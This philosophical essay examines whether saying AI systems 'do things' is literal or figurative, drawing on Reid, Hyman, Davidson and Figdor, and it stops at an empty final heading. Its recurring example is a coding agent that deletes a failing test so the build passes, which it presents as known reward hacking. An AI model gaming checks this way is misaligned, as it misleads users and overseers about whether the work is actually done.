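# The "façon de parler" objection: is talk of AI systems doing things merely figurative?

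## The objection and the argument behind it

Engineers, journalists and ordinary users say that AI systems write code, refuse requests, drive cars and delete files. Sceptics who raise the façon de parler objection reply that this is only a manner of speaking, which is what the French phrase means, and that nobody should take it literally. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of action, the branch of philosophy concerned with what it is to do something and what sorts of thing can do it.

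Hong Yu Wong, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, gave the objection its present form. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) reports that some sceptics treat talk of AI doing things like saying that a volcano destroyed a village, a scarecrow frightened birds away, detergent cleaned a stain or a sunflower turned toward the sun. The sceptics regard all such sentences as mere turns of phrase, an attitude Wong sums up as "nothing hangs on it". They hold that real doing is what people, bats, bees and buffaloes do.

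That list of animals limits what the sceptic can argue. The sceptic counts bees as doers, so whatever the sceptic thinks an AI system lacks must be something that bees have. It cannot be human powers of reflection, since bees presumably lack those too. Being alive is not enough to make something a doer, because sunflowers are alive and the sceptic counts them, like volcanoes, as non-doers.

Wong does not name any sceptics or give an argument for their view, and suggests that "dismissive" would be a better word for them. Related views do have named defenders. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, records a symposium in May 2026 at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that present-day language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. But Hattiangadi still thinks it matters how people describe these systems, because she worries that people who treat them as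 agents will trust them when they should not.

Wong contrasts the sceptics with the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The 2020 edition defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts (inputs from their surroundings) and perform actions. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig never defend the assumption that artificial systems are agents.

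The complaint is fair, though Russell and Norvig are more guarded than their preface suggests. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from an earlier edition, they count as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. They add that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but they note that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. A sceptic can accept such a permissive definition without conceding anything, but cannot cite it in support, because a tool of analysis may suit one system much better than another. Viewing a coding program that works for hours as an agent may help people understand it, even if the same approach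 is little help with a calculator.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Wong's sceptics offer comparisons but no explicit argument, so anyone assessing the objection has to supply one. The reconstruction below needs three premises to get from the volcano comparison to the conclusion.

1. Sentences that report an AI system as doing something are like "The volcano destroyed the village".
2. "The volcano destroyed the village" is merely figurative: a speaker uses it to convey something other than what it literally means.
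3. Nothing of importance depends on merely figurative talk.

Conclusion: nothing of importance depends on talk of AI systems doing things.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the AI sentences are also merely figurative. Adding premise 3 gives the conclusion that "nothing hangs on it".

The argument's weak point is the word "like". Any two sentences are alike in some respect, so the inference works only if the AI sentences share the feature that makes the volcano sentence figurative. The sceptic therefore has to say what that feature is. Depending on the answer, premise 1 becomes the claim that AI systems, like volcanoes, have no minds, or the claim that they have no goals, and these claims need different evidence.

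The premises also have to be judged on different grounds. Premise 1 is mostly about how AI systems behave and how they work inside, and Wong proposes to combine these two kinds of evidence. Premise 2 depends on what verbs like "destroy" and "clean" mean, so no discovery about AI could make it true or false. The philosopher John Hyman would reject it outright, because he holds in *Three Fallacies about Action* that to act is to cause a change, and that soap and wind act in the ordinary sense of the word.

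Premise 3 is practical, and it has two readings. The defensible one is that once everyone knows what happened, nothing further depends on whether the sentence reporting it was literal. The broader reading, that nothing depends on what a figurative sentence conveys, is false, because villagers need to know that the volcano destroyed the village even if the sentence telling them so is figurative. For AI, we can test the defensible reading by asking whether anyone would predict, trust, blame or restrain a system differently after learning that it literally did something.

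Refuting one premise would defeat this argument, but it would not show that AI systems are agents in any rich sense. Suppose premise 2 is false and volcanoes literally destroy villages. The sceptic can then grant that AI systems literally delete files too, but insist that they do so only in the way that volcanoes destroy villages, and that this way of doing something doesn't matter. This reply gives up the claim that such talk is figurative but keeps the comparison with volcanoes. Whether it works depends on how many ways of doing something there are.

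### Causal, minimal and intentional agency

The thinnest of them is causal agency, which is bringing about a change in something, with or without a mind or a goal. Agency in this very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, because things act on one another whenever they enter into causal relations. For example, the lava acts on the houses, and the detergent acts on the stain.

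Philosophers more often mean intentional agency, which is acting for reasons or under an intention. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made this the standard notion in the 1950s and 1960s. On their account, something done by accident counts as an action only if the same event was intentional under another description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". An eruption isn't intentional under any description, so on this account a volcano never acts.

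Minimal agency lies between these. It is goal-directed behaviour guided by the whole system, and it requires neither language nor reflection. Physiologists draw a related distinction between a reflex, which is inflexible, and an action, in which the whole animal pursues a goal and varies its means. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give two examples. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room and switches itself on and off as the level of dust varies. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep their limits in mind. They argue that both differ fundamentally from a grain of sand tossed about by a current, even if the grain follows a similar path.

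Writers define minimal agency differently. Facal reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, uses the term for goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues had earlier reserved it for systems that also maintain themselves through metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes AI systems. The broader definition suits this dispute better because it lets us examine an AI system's behaviour before deciding whether the system can be an agent.

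The retreating sceptic's position is that AI systems have only causal agency. This goes further than the common doubt that AI systems have beliefs or act for reasons, which concerns only intentional agency. A sceptic who accepts that bees do things, without crediting them with reasons, has already accepted that something less than intentional agency is enough for doing things. That sceptic must therefore show that AI systems lack minimal agency as well.

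### Can the system act at all?

Wong separates two questions that philosophers of action have seldom kept apart. The problem of action is whether a particular stretch of behaviour is something the system did or something that merely happened to it. A person who raises a hand in greeting does something, but if a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the hand rise, the movement happens to the person. In thinking, there is the same contrast between working through a problem to its solution and having the solution pop up while the mind wanders. The problem of agenthood is the more general question of whether the system can act at all.

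The second question is logically prior, because a system that cannot act has no actions to pick out. Philosophers could still start with the problem of action because they wrote almost entirely about healthy adult humans, and hardly anyone doubted that those were agents. The further one moves from that case, to infants, animals unlike ourselves and machines, the less one can assume that the subject is an agent. Wong concludes that serious work on the problem of action in AI has to wait for an answer about agenthood.

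Something like the active–passive contrast is easy to find in a machine. Wong's example is the difference between an output that results from learning and one that results from a glitch in the circuit. Wong warns, though, that drawing this contrast does not show that the first output is active in any substantial way. All sorts of devices can work properly or malfunction, whether or not they are agents. A heater controlled by a thermostat, for example, may come on because the room has cooled or because a wire has shorted, but few people would infer from this difference that thermostats act.

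The order is less strict in practice than in logic. Wong allows that we can't decide whether a system is an agent without some idea of which of its central behaviours would be actions if any were. An inquiry into agenthood therefore has to look at cases, and the most instructive AI cases now come from software that works with little supervision.

### The coding agent and its five comparisons

A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and produces a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as new text, and the model then produces the next command. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or a person or preset limit stops it. Unlike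 a chatbot's words, which have effects only through the people who read them, an agent's words can change files directly.

By late 2026, these systems do a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives October estimates from a later OpenAI report, published in November. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23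 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent.

Suppose someone tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and reports whether the result is right. The agent edits the program and runs the test, which fails again. Then it deletes the test. Nothing fails any more, but the fault is still in the program. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting tests among the known ways coding agents earn reward during training without solving the task, and *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that change the tests instead of building what the user asked for.

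"The agent deleted the check" can report any of the three kinds of agency. As a causal claim, it means that the system's output caused the file to be removed. As a claim of minimal agency, it also means that the deletion was a step toward a goal, and that the system would have tried something else if the file had been locked. As an intentional claim, it means that the system deleted the check because it took this to be an easy way to get a pass. Words like "cheated" usually imply the intentional claim. The programmer can confirm the causal claim from the log, but that does not establish the other two. Locking the file and running the task again would provide evidence about the system's goals, but would not by itself show that the system had reasons.

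The fact that the programmer set the goal doesn't settle the matter either. Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly specify the end goals of such systems, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans. In the example, the programmer asked for a passing check, but nobody asked for a deletion.

Four of the cases to compare with this one come from Wong's sceptics. A fifth is the thermostat, which Wong uses elsewhere in the article to show that a purely physical description of a device can leave out the device's purpose.

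| Case | Typical sentence | Did people make it for a purpose? | Does it adjust to conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | The volcano destroyed the village. | No | No |
| Detergent | The detergent cleaned the stain. | Yes | No |
| Scarecrow | The scarecrow scared off the birds. | Yes | No |
| Sunflower | The sunflower turned to the sun. | No | Yes, to the light |
| Thermostat | The thermostat turned the heating on. | Yes | Yes, to the temperature |
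| Coding agent | The agent deleted the check. | Yes | Yes, to the result of each step |

The sceptics wrongly treat their examples as interchangeable. The scarecrow works because birds mistake it for a person, so it naturally fits the view that AI systems only look like agents. The detergent's purpose belongs to its makers and users. The sunflower has no maker, and its movement tracks the sun and benefits the plant itself.

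The volcano gives the argument its most vivid sentence but has the least in common with the coding agent. The thermostat has the most, so a sceptic who wants premise 1 to be plausible should argue from the thermostat. But then premise 2 must be that "The thermostat turned the heating on" is merely figurative, which is much harder to believe, because people install thermostats to turn the heating on.

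## Do volcanoes and detergents literally do anything?

According to Premise 2, "The volcano destroyed the village" is merely figurative. Anyone who defends this premise has to explain why speakers of every language use active verbs for lifeless things, apparently without any sense that they are being poetic. Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher who founded the "common sense" school, offered an explanation in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788).

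### Reid's case: verbs like old furniture

The first of those essays, available in modernised English as Reid's *Active Power in General* (2004), begins with grammar. Every language Reid knew of had active and passive verbs. In "Raphael drew the cartoons", the subject of the active verb stands for the agent and the object for the thing acted on. Reid inferred that the people who first formed languages already distinguished acting from being acted on, and that they devised active verbs for real agents.

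People also use active verbs for things that, in Reid's view, do nothing. He thought that when children and early peoples see something change and can find no outside cause, they suppose that it changed itself and is therefore alive. Early peoples thought this of the wind, the sea and the sun, so for them "the wind blows" literally described what a living thing was doing. Later generations kept the verb after they stopped believing the wind was alive.

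Reid's model was "the sun rises". Educated people still say this, even among themselves, though they know that day follows night because the earth turns. On his account, "the wind blows" is a relic of the same kind, and "The volcano destroyed the village" would be another.

Reid also argued that lifeless things cannot be agents. He held that a power to produce an effect must include the power not to produce it, because otherwise the effect is simply necessary. Something must then settle which of the two happens, and Reid could conceive of nothing but a will that would do so. Willing requires some conception of what one wills, so a being with active power must also have understanding. Lava cannot avoid destroying the houses in its path, so it has no active power, and the destruction is not something it does. Reid thought this conclusion highly probable rather than certain. Alvarez (2010),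 in *Thomas Reid*, observes that Reid wavers between saying that active power implies a will and saying that it strongly suggests one.

This argument is of little use to the sceptics Wong describes, because they count bees as doers. Reid believed that the lower animals must follow whatever impulse is strongest at the moment. If so, a bee cannot hold back either, and by Reid's standard it does no more than the lava does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* allows that, on his view, some animals might have a will and act voluntarily, but they would still lack the control over it that active power requires.

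The historical argument doesn't need the strict standard, but it has other problems. If "the sun rises" means that the sun moves around a motionless earth, the sentence is false, but that doesn't make it figurative. If it means that the sun comes into view above the horizon, the sentence is literally true. The comparison also fits the volcano poorly. Astronomers discovered that the motion people had described was not taking place, whereas lava does destroy houses. People stopped believing that the mountain was alive, but saying that it destroyed houses doesn't imply that it was.

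Reid himself supplied the best example against his case. In *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, a later essay in the same book, he remarks that words can keep their sound while their meaning gradually widens. For ancient mathematicians, multiplying a number always made it larger. We now multiply six by a half and get three, which would have been absurd in the old usage, but no one today regards it as a metaphor. If "destroy" once implied a living destroyer, it may have widened in the same way, and people who now say that volcanoes destroy things would be speaking literally. Reid came close to granting this when he allowed a second, "lax" sense of "cause" and "power". Alvarez reports that Reid thought custom had authorised this sense and physicists had adopted it. He denied only that it was the proper sense.

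The history is also uncertain. Reid relied partly on reports of peoples who worshipped the sun and moon, and partly on the structure of language, which was what he wanted to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the earliest recorded English use of "agent" to a treatise on alchemy from 1471, where the word meant a force capable of acting on matter. This record doesn't refute Reid's account, which concerns a much earlier period, but it gives no sign that English speakers first used "agent" only for persons and later extended it to substances.

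### What "grind", "bend" and "kill" mean

John Hyman bases his argument on what verbs of action mean now, regardless of what people once believed. He reasons that if the meaning of such a verb included thought or intention, the verb would need a different meaning when applied to something that cannot think. He finds no such difference. "Grind" means the same whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, and "bend" means the same whether a blacksmith or the wind does the bending.

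On Hyman's account, the shared meaning is that the subject causes a change. Many verbs have paired uses that show this, as in "the butter melts" and "Paul melts the butter". The second use adds only that Paul caused the melting, which the sun can also do. "Destroy" has no such pair, since villages do not "destroy" in the way that butter melts, but we can explain it similarly. To destroy a village is to cause its ruin. To clean something is to make it clean, which soap does, so Hyman takes the phrase "cleansing agent" literally.

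Saying that a person cleaned a stain with detergent is compatible with saying that the detergent cleaned it. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, consider a man who drops a lump of zinc into acid, which then dissolves it. They count both the man and the acid as agents, each with the power to cause a certain event, though only the man can choose whether to use his power. Hyman adds that we happily say Louis XIV built Versailles, knowing that he laid none of the stones. When someone insists that a man who hires an assassin doesn't "strictly speaking" kill the victim, Hyman takes this to mean that the man doesn't do it personally. Similarly, if the programmer's instruction led the coding agent to delete the check, "The programmer deleted the check" and "The agent deleted the check" may both be literally true of the same deletion.

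Some verbs do imply something about the agent's mind. To kill is to cause a death, but to murder is to kill wickedly or unlawfully, which a shark cannot do. Anyone who calls a shark murderous is therefore either speaking figuratively or confused, while someone who says "The shark killed the swimmer" is neither. So Hyman's method does not make every sentence literal, because it separates verbs that describe only a change and its cause from verbs that also describe a state of mind.

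A listener may still assume a good deal about the subject of a "mindless" verb. If we hear that Paul built a shed, we assume that he knew what he was doing, but we don't assume this of wasps that build a nest. Hyman compares this with hearing that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square. We assume that the Pope was dressed because of what we know about popes, not because "walked" means one thing for popes and another for cats. Likewise, someone who hears that an AI system deleted a company's records and pictures a deliberate act is relying on beliefs about AI systems, not on the meaning of "deleted".

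Reid's suspicion that people see life in everything can still be pressed as a charge of anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they were human. Hyman concedes that the habit exists. He borrows an example from P. F. Strawson, in which a boulder rolls down a mountain and flattens a hut. An onlooker may dimly identify with the hut or the boulder. But whatever the onlooker feels, the hut is in ruins because the boulder flattened it. Similarly, an insurance assessor who didn't identify with a volcano at all would still write that it destroyed the village.

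Hyman's evidence consists of examples and dictionary definitions, with no survey of how speakers understand them. He also says that non-philosophers don't think of themselves as using "agent" and "action" metaphorically, but a claim about what people think needs better support than he gives it. His case about the verbs is stronger, because we can see without a theory or a survey that "bend" means the same thing whether a blacksmith or the wind does the bending.

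### Locke, inert matter and things that only react

Many philosophers denied that lifeless things act. Hyman traces this denial to a seventeenth-century doctrine that matter is inert and never a source of change in its own right. He finds the doctrine's influence especially clear in John Locke's account of active power, the ability to produce change. Locke argued that when one billiard ball strikes another, the first loses as much motion as the second gains, so it passes motion on without producing any. He concluded that we get a clear idea of producing motion only from finding that we can move our limbs merely by willing it.

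Hyman replies that the distinction between passing motion on and producing it makes no sense. When a bus driver transfers children from a school to a playing field, we can check that the same children get off as got on, but motion isn't the sort of thing that could be the same item before and after a collision. Locke is left with the point that the total quantity of motion stays constant. If that were enough to show that the first ball did not act, an action would have to add to the total, and so break a law of nature. Human beings can't do this either, since the physics of energy applies to a person's arm exactly as it applies to a billiard ball, so Locke's argument would rule out human action too. Hyman thinks Locke avoided this result only because he did not yet see human beings as fully part of nature.

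Reid also accepted the inert-matter doctrine, and it led him to hold, as Alvarez explains, that we can be sure that we will our arms to move, but not that our willing moves them. Some unknown agent might move them instead. Reid thought this harmless, since a person remains morally responsible for what he wills. But it means that we could not be certain that Raphael drew the cartoons, in Reid's strict sense of "agent", even though this was supposed to be a clear case of agency, in contrast to the wind.

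People make a similar point about AI when they say that a system merely passes on what its programmers and training data put into it. This may bear on whether the system has purposes of its own, but it doesn't show that the system causes nothing, because a thing can pass on what it received and still bring about a change.

Twentieth-century philosophers found other grounds for denying that lifeless things are agents. Richard Taylor argued that they only react, whereas true agents move themselves. Alvarez and Hyman answer that this sounds right for sticks and stones but much less so for acid, radium, the sun or a volcano. They add that nothing, except perhaps God, is purely active. What happens when one thing acts on another depends both on what the things are like and on the circumstances. If we stress the circumstances, anything can look passive, even a person who takes an umbrella because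 it is raining.

Taylor also pointed out that it is never "up to" a volume of acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman agree, but they deny that anything follows about whether the acid dissolves it. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, distinguishes two-way powers, which their owner can exercise or not when the opportunity arises, from one-way powers, which must operate when the conditions are right. Cooking an omelette exercises a two-way power, while dissolving zinc and hearing a sound exercise one-way powers. Reid's argument assumes that only two-way powers count as powers. Alvarez uses two-way powers to define human agency, but treats it as a special case of something found throughout nature. This preserves what is plausible in Reid without making the volcano sentence figurative.

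### Davidson on what a person does

Hyman's argument does not rule out the most influential rival view. He assumes that if acting always required intention, every verb that reports an action would have to include intention in its meaning. But a verb can report an event without specifying whether it was an action. "He rolled out of bed" is true both of someone who got up and of someone who fell out while asleep.

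In his essay "Agency" (1971), Donald Davidson builds on cases like this to ask which events in a person's life are things the person did and which merely happened to the person. One of his examples is spilling a cup of coffee. I may spill it on purpose, knowing it is coffee. If I spill it on purpose but think it is tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, though an unintended one. If you jog my hand, it isn't my action. As with the burglar alerted by the light, Davidson's test is whether the event was intentional under some description. When I mistake the coffee for tea, "emptying the cup" is such a description, but when you jog my hand there is none.

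Davidson's remark about the third case bears on premise 2. Even when you jog my hand, he says, it isn't incorrect to say that I spilled the coffee. The sentence is true although no action of mine took place. He treats lifeless things similarly. If a ball hits a window and the glass shatters, he accepts that the ball broke the window, and takes this as short for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. Likewise, "The volcano destroyed the village" would be short for saying that its eruption caused the destruction. Davidson denies that the volcano is an agent, but since a shortened statement isn't a figurative one, his view doesn't support the claim that the sentence about it is a metaphor.

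Davidson's view can be read as a claim about the word "agency" or about a narrower subject that he uses the word to mark out. Hyman reads the tradition in the first way. He complains that philosophers don't regard themselves as having introduced a technical sense, and he calls it "absurdly provincial" to confine agency to human beings. The restriction does look wrong as a claim about the ordinary word, since chemists and pharmacists routinely use "agent" for things without intentions. But Davidson's opening question is about persons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends reading the theory that grew out of his work as an account of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind. On that reading, the theory doesn't conflict with Hyman's claim that soap cleans, and a sceptic about AI who cites Davidson is denying that AI systems have intentional agency.

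Davidson thought that ordinary language treats persons differently, in that we can stretch a description of what a person did, like an accordion, to include its later effects. If Jones swings a bat, the bat hits a ball and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement led to the breakage. Davidson suggested that this "accordion effect" was a mark of agency, but volcanoes seem to show it too. If an eruption throws up ash, the ash settles on a roof and the roof collapses under the weight, people say that the volcano destroyed the house. So the fact that people readily stretch "It issued a command" into "It deleted the file" cannot establish that a coding agent acts intentionally.

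### The scarecrow and the sunflower

Another of the sceptics' examples uses the verb "scare", which requires a mind only in the creature that takes fright, as when thunder scares dogs. A scarecrow that frightens birds away causes a change in them, so it acts by Hyman's definition even though it never moves. Hyman also allows that one thing can act by causing another to act, so the scarecrow is the agent of the scaring and the birds are the agents of their flight. Later, the scarecrow may keep birds from landing at all. Hyman doesn't class preventing a change as an action, so "The scarecrow kept the birds off" can be literally true without reporting an action in his sense.

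The volcano sentence has an object, the village, and means that the volcano caused something to happen to it. "The sunflower turned to the sun" has no object. Like "The weathervane turned to the north", it describes a change without specifying the cause. We have to look at the plant to learn that its own growth produces the movement. The volcano and sunflower sentences are both literally true, but we can't tell from the grammar of the sunflower sentence alone that the plant did anything. The sunflower's turning also serves the plant, which raises a question about goals that doesn't arise for the volcano.

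### Which verbs need a mind?

These cases suggest a rough test for the verbs people apply to AI systems. We can ask whether a verb could take a subject that plainly has no mind and still mean the same thing.

| Verb | With a mindless subject | What the literal use requires of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| delete | A timer script deletes old logs. | It causes data to disappear. |
| send | A beacon sends a signal. | It causes something to go somewhere. |
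| sort | A sieve sorts gravel by size. | It causes things to end up in groups. |
| decide | A coin toss decides who bats first, in another sense of the word. | It settles on one option over others. |
| refuse | "The engine refused to start" is a figure of speech. | It grasps a request and declines it. |
| lie | No literal example. | It says what it believes to be false, in order to mislead. |
| try | No clear example; a bee may try to get through a window. | It has a goal and makes an attempt at it. |

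"Delete", "send" and "sort" can literally describe what an AI system does. "The agent deleted the check" is literally true if the agent's output caused the file to be removed. "Refuse" and "lie", like "murder", require more than causing a result. When a chatbot declines to give instructions for making a weapon, "It refused" is literally true only if the system recognized the request as a request and turned it down. A dictionary can't settle whether any system does that, because it depends on how the system works.

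"Try" falls between these groups. It requires a goal, but few people would insist that the bee at the window has reflected on its options. So a system with only minimal agency could try to do something.

It is not always clear whether a verb requires a mind. A printer writes a page in the sense of putting marks on paper, but "write a program" normally means composing it, and people may disagree about whether composing requires a mind. Davidson listed taking a square root, along with lying and cheating, among the things people can do only intentionally. Pocket calculators give square roots, so either they don't literally take them or the verb requires less than Davidson supposed. Davidson also observed that no one can misread a sign on purpose, yet misreading is still an action because it is a failed attempt at reading. So "The agent misread the instruction" may credit the system with an aim.

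We can't tell from the word "do" whether something is an action. Alvarez points out that fainting and digesting food are both things we do, though neither is an action of ours. A sceptic can therefore grant that AI systems "do things" without conceding that they act. Linguists pick out agents by testing which sentences a verb can appear in, rather than by looking at the verb alone.

### The objection restated

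Premise 2 is probably false, then. "The volcano destroyed the village" is literally true on Hyman's account and on Davidson's, and Reid's case against it depends on a doctrine about matter that would make human action doubtful too. The original argument fails with it. The sceptic can reply by dropping the word "figurative" and keeping the volcano:

1. AI systems cause changes, as volcanoes do, but they have neither minimal nor intentional agency.
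2. Once we know what a system without minimal or intentional agency has caused, nothing further of importance depends on saying that it did it.

Conclusion: once we know what an AI system has caused, nothing further of importance depends on saying that it did it.

This version is harder to answer, because no fact about the meaning of "delete" counts against it. It also commits the sceptic to more, because the first premise is now a claim about how AI systems work, and evidence about a particular system could show it to be false. Denying that AI systems have intentional agency would not be enough, since the sceptics count bees as doers. John Searle's arguments that machines only behave as if they had minds would therefore have to rule out more than intentional agency to help the sceptic here.

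A smaller set of sentences may still be figurative. If AI systems have no beliefs or intentions, "It lied" and "It refused" cannot be literally true in the sense those verbs have for people. Speakers may then be using the verbs as metaphors, or the verbs may be acquiring a wider meaning, as "multiply" did when people began to multiply by fractions.

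## Metaphor, extended meaning, technical sense and pretence

Programmers often report an agent's purpose along with its action, as in "The agent deleted the check to make the build pass." A build is the automatic process that assembles a program and runs its tests, and it fails if any test fails. Deleting something does not require a mind, so "The agent deleted the check" can be literally true. The words "to make the build pass" attribute a goal to the system, so a sceptic who still considers the sentence figurative should object to them.

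"Figurative" could mean several things here. The words we use for what AI systems do might be live metaphors, or old metaphors that have become second meanings. Programmers might be using them in a technical sense. The words might make no sense when applied to a machine, or the speaker might only be pretending that the machine does these things. An established second meaning or technical sense would not support the objection, because someone who uses a word in either way is speaking literally.

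### Live and worn metaphors

In "What Metaphors Mean" (1978), Donald Davidson argued that the words in a metaphor mean only what they literally mean. On this view, "Juliet is the sun" is false, and Romeo uses the falsehood to make us notice something about Juliet, as a picture might, without conveying a hidden message. Max Black had defended a rival account in the 1950s. He thought that when someone calls a man a wolf, hearers use common beliefs about wolves to organise their view of the man. The speaker thereby conveys a content of its own, which a literal paraphrase captures only in part.

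If coding agents have no goals, on Davidson's account the sentence about the build is false, and the programmer says it so that colleagues will notice how much the agent resembles a pupil who tears up a bad report. On Black's account, the programmer uses common beliefs about cheats to convey something that may be true of the system.

We can test either version by looking at what people do with the sentence next. Nobody who understands Romeo's "Juliet is the sun" asks how hot she is, but programmers do ask the questions that a literal purpose would invite. They ask whether the agent would have left the check alone if the build had already been passing, and whether it would have rewritten the check if the file had been locked. They then change the agent's permissions according to the answers. This counts against treating the sentence as merely decorative, but it doesn't prove that the sentence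 is literal, since an engineer who pictures electricity as flowing water also draws predictions from the picture.

A metaphor can also become literal by giving a word a second meaning. Davidson supposed that rivers and bottles once had mouths only metaphorically, but now have them literally because "mouth" has acquired a second meaning. Perhaps purpose phrases have too, so that "to make the build pass" means something different when the subject is software. This would differ from what happened to "multiply", whose single meaning widened to cover new cases. If purpose phrases had widened in that way, a programmer who used one of both an agent and a colleague would be crediting them with the same thing, which the sceptic wants to deny.

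The test for whether a phrase has split into two meanings is whether the expectations that come with its original use carry over to the new one. People who talk about the mouth of a bottle don't expect it to have teeth. But people who say that an agent deleted a check to get a pass do expect it to behave in some ways like a person with that aim, for instance by trying something else if the deletion fails. So if the phrase is acquiring a second meaning, that meaning is still close to the first.

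### Technical senses

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, points out that "agent" has a "lightweight technical sense" in AI, and cites Russell and Norvig's definition as its source. Physicists similarly gave "work" a technical sense, in which someone who holds a suitcase still for an hour does no work.

A technical sense needs a definition, or at least a practice that experts could spell out. AI researchers have one for "agent", but they have not redefined "to make the build pass". A sceptic could propose that a system does one thing to bring about another if training rewarded it for the second and the first made the second more likely, but this definition is too loose. Suppose the agent deleted the check while clearing out old files. The definition is satisfied, because training had rewarded the agent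 for passing builds and the deletion made a pass more likely. But a programmer who knew the facts would deny that the agent deleted the check to make the build pass. The programmer would be drawing a distinction that the definition misses, and it seems to be the ordinary one between what people do on purpose and what they do incidentally.

### Nonsense

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker offer a harsher diagnosis. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they criticise colleagues who write that the brain believes or decides things. They argue that only a whole animal can believe or decide, and that applying these words to one of its parts is nonsense. Philosophers call this sort of error a category mistake. "The number seven is asleep" is an example, since numbers are not the kind of thing that can be asleep or awake. Bennett and Hacker build on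 Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees or is blind.

Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, applies similar considerations to chatbots. Mollema grants that language models have mastered the use of language, but argues that people wrongly infer from this that there is a living speaker. For Mollema, psychological words make sense only when applied to things that maintain themselves, as organisms do. On this view, saying that the agent in our example has a purpose would make no more sense than saying that the number seven is asleep.

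However, the negation of a nonsensical sentence is also nonsense. We learn nothing from "The number seven is not asleep", but a programmer learns a good deal from "The agent did not delete the check to make the build pass; it was clearing out old files", and could look for evidence of it. The argument about brains does not easily apply to coding agents either, because they aren't parts of animals. Wittgenstein's remark also allows for things that behave like human beings, and agents do so rather more than brains do.

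Mollema also calls talk of the mind a *façon de parler*, even when we apply it to people, because it gathers many facets of behaviour and feeling under one concept. If so, sceptics cannot distinguish machines from people just by calling talk of machine minds a manner of speaking.

### Figdor's case for the literal reading

Biologists had a version of this dispute before AI researchers did. As García Rodríguez (2020) observes in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, people ordinarily apply psychological words to humans and other animals, but scientists have begun to apply some of them to other living things. In a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova gives examples from scientific journals, including the claims that a plant's root cap shows awareness and that neurons represent confidence in a decision. Smortchkova thinks most readers would resist taking these claims literally.

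Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, takes psychological claims about subjects such as neurons and plants literally. Her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) surveys the alternatives, which include treating such claims as nonsense, metaphor or technical usage, and defends a view she calls Literalism. She holds that when scientists use psychological words to state facts, the words refer to the same capacities whatever the subject. For example, "predict" refers to the same kind of activity whether scientists apply it to neurons, pea plants, dogs or children, even if it turns out that neurons never predict anything.

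Figdor argues in *The Problem* that words for activities extend to new subjects in ways that words for objects do not. She also attacks the assumption that human beings set the standard, which we have already given up for perception. We may learn what deciding is from our own case, but she writes in *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that it doesn't follow that the human case determines what counts as really deciding.

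Mathematical models give literalists further support. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option over another builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and the subject then chooses. Psychologists use the model to predict how long people take over simple choices and how often they get them wrong. In 2014, neuroscientists found that it also fits how fruit flies tell apart two concentrations of an odour. A literalist can argue that if the same equations describe flies and people, "decide" refers to the same capacity in both.

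But the equations came from physics, where they describe a particle that drifts in a fluid until it hits a boundary. A grain of pollen in water can satisfy them without deciding anything, so shared mathematics is not enough to show that a system decides. The literalist must add that the drifting quantity is evidence and that reaching the threshold is a choice, and the critic disputes both descriptions.

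A critic may say instead that "decide" is literal in both cases but refers to a more limited capacity in the fly. Figdor, in *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, considers this the strongest competitor to her own position. She replies that its defenders need a principled way to separate the two referents without assuming that only the richer capacity is the real one. That demand is fair, but a literalist also needs a reason to count the two capacities as one.

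Figdor wrote about living things, so applying her view to software is a further step. If it does apply, "to make the build pass" ascribes the same kind of purpose to the agent as it would to a colleague. The sentence might still be false. A sceptic who is sure that AI systems have no goals could accept Literalism and conclude that programmers who talk this way are mistaken, which is a more serious charge than saying they are speaking figuratively.

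### Inverted commas and drifting meanings

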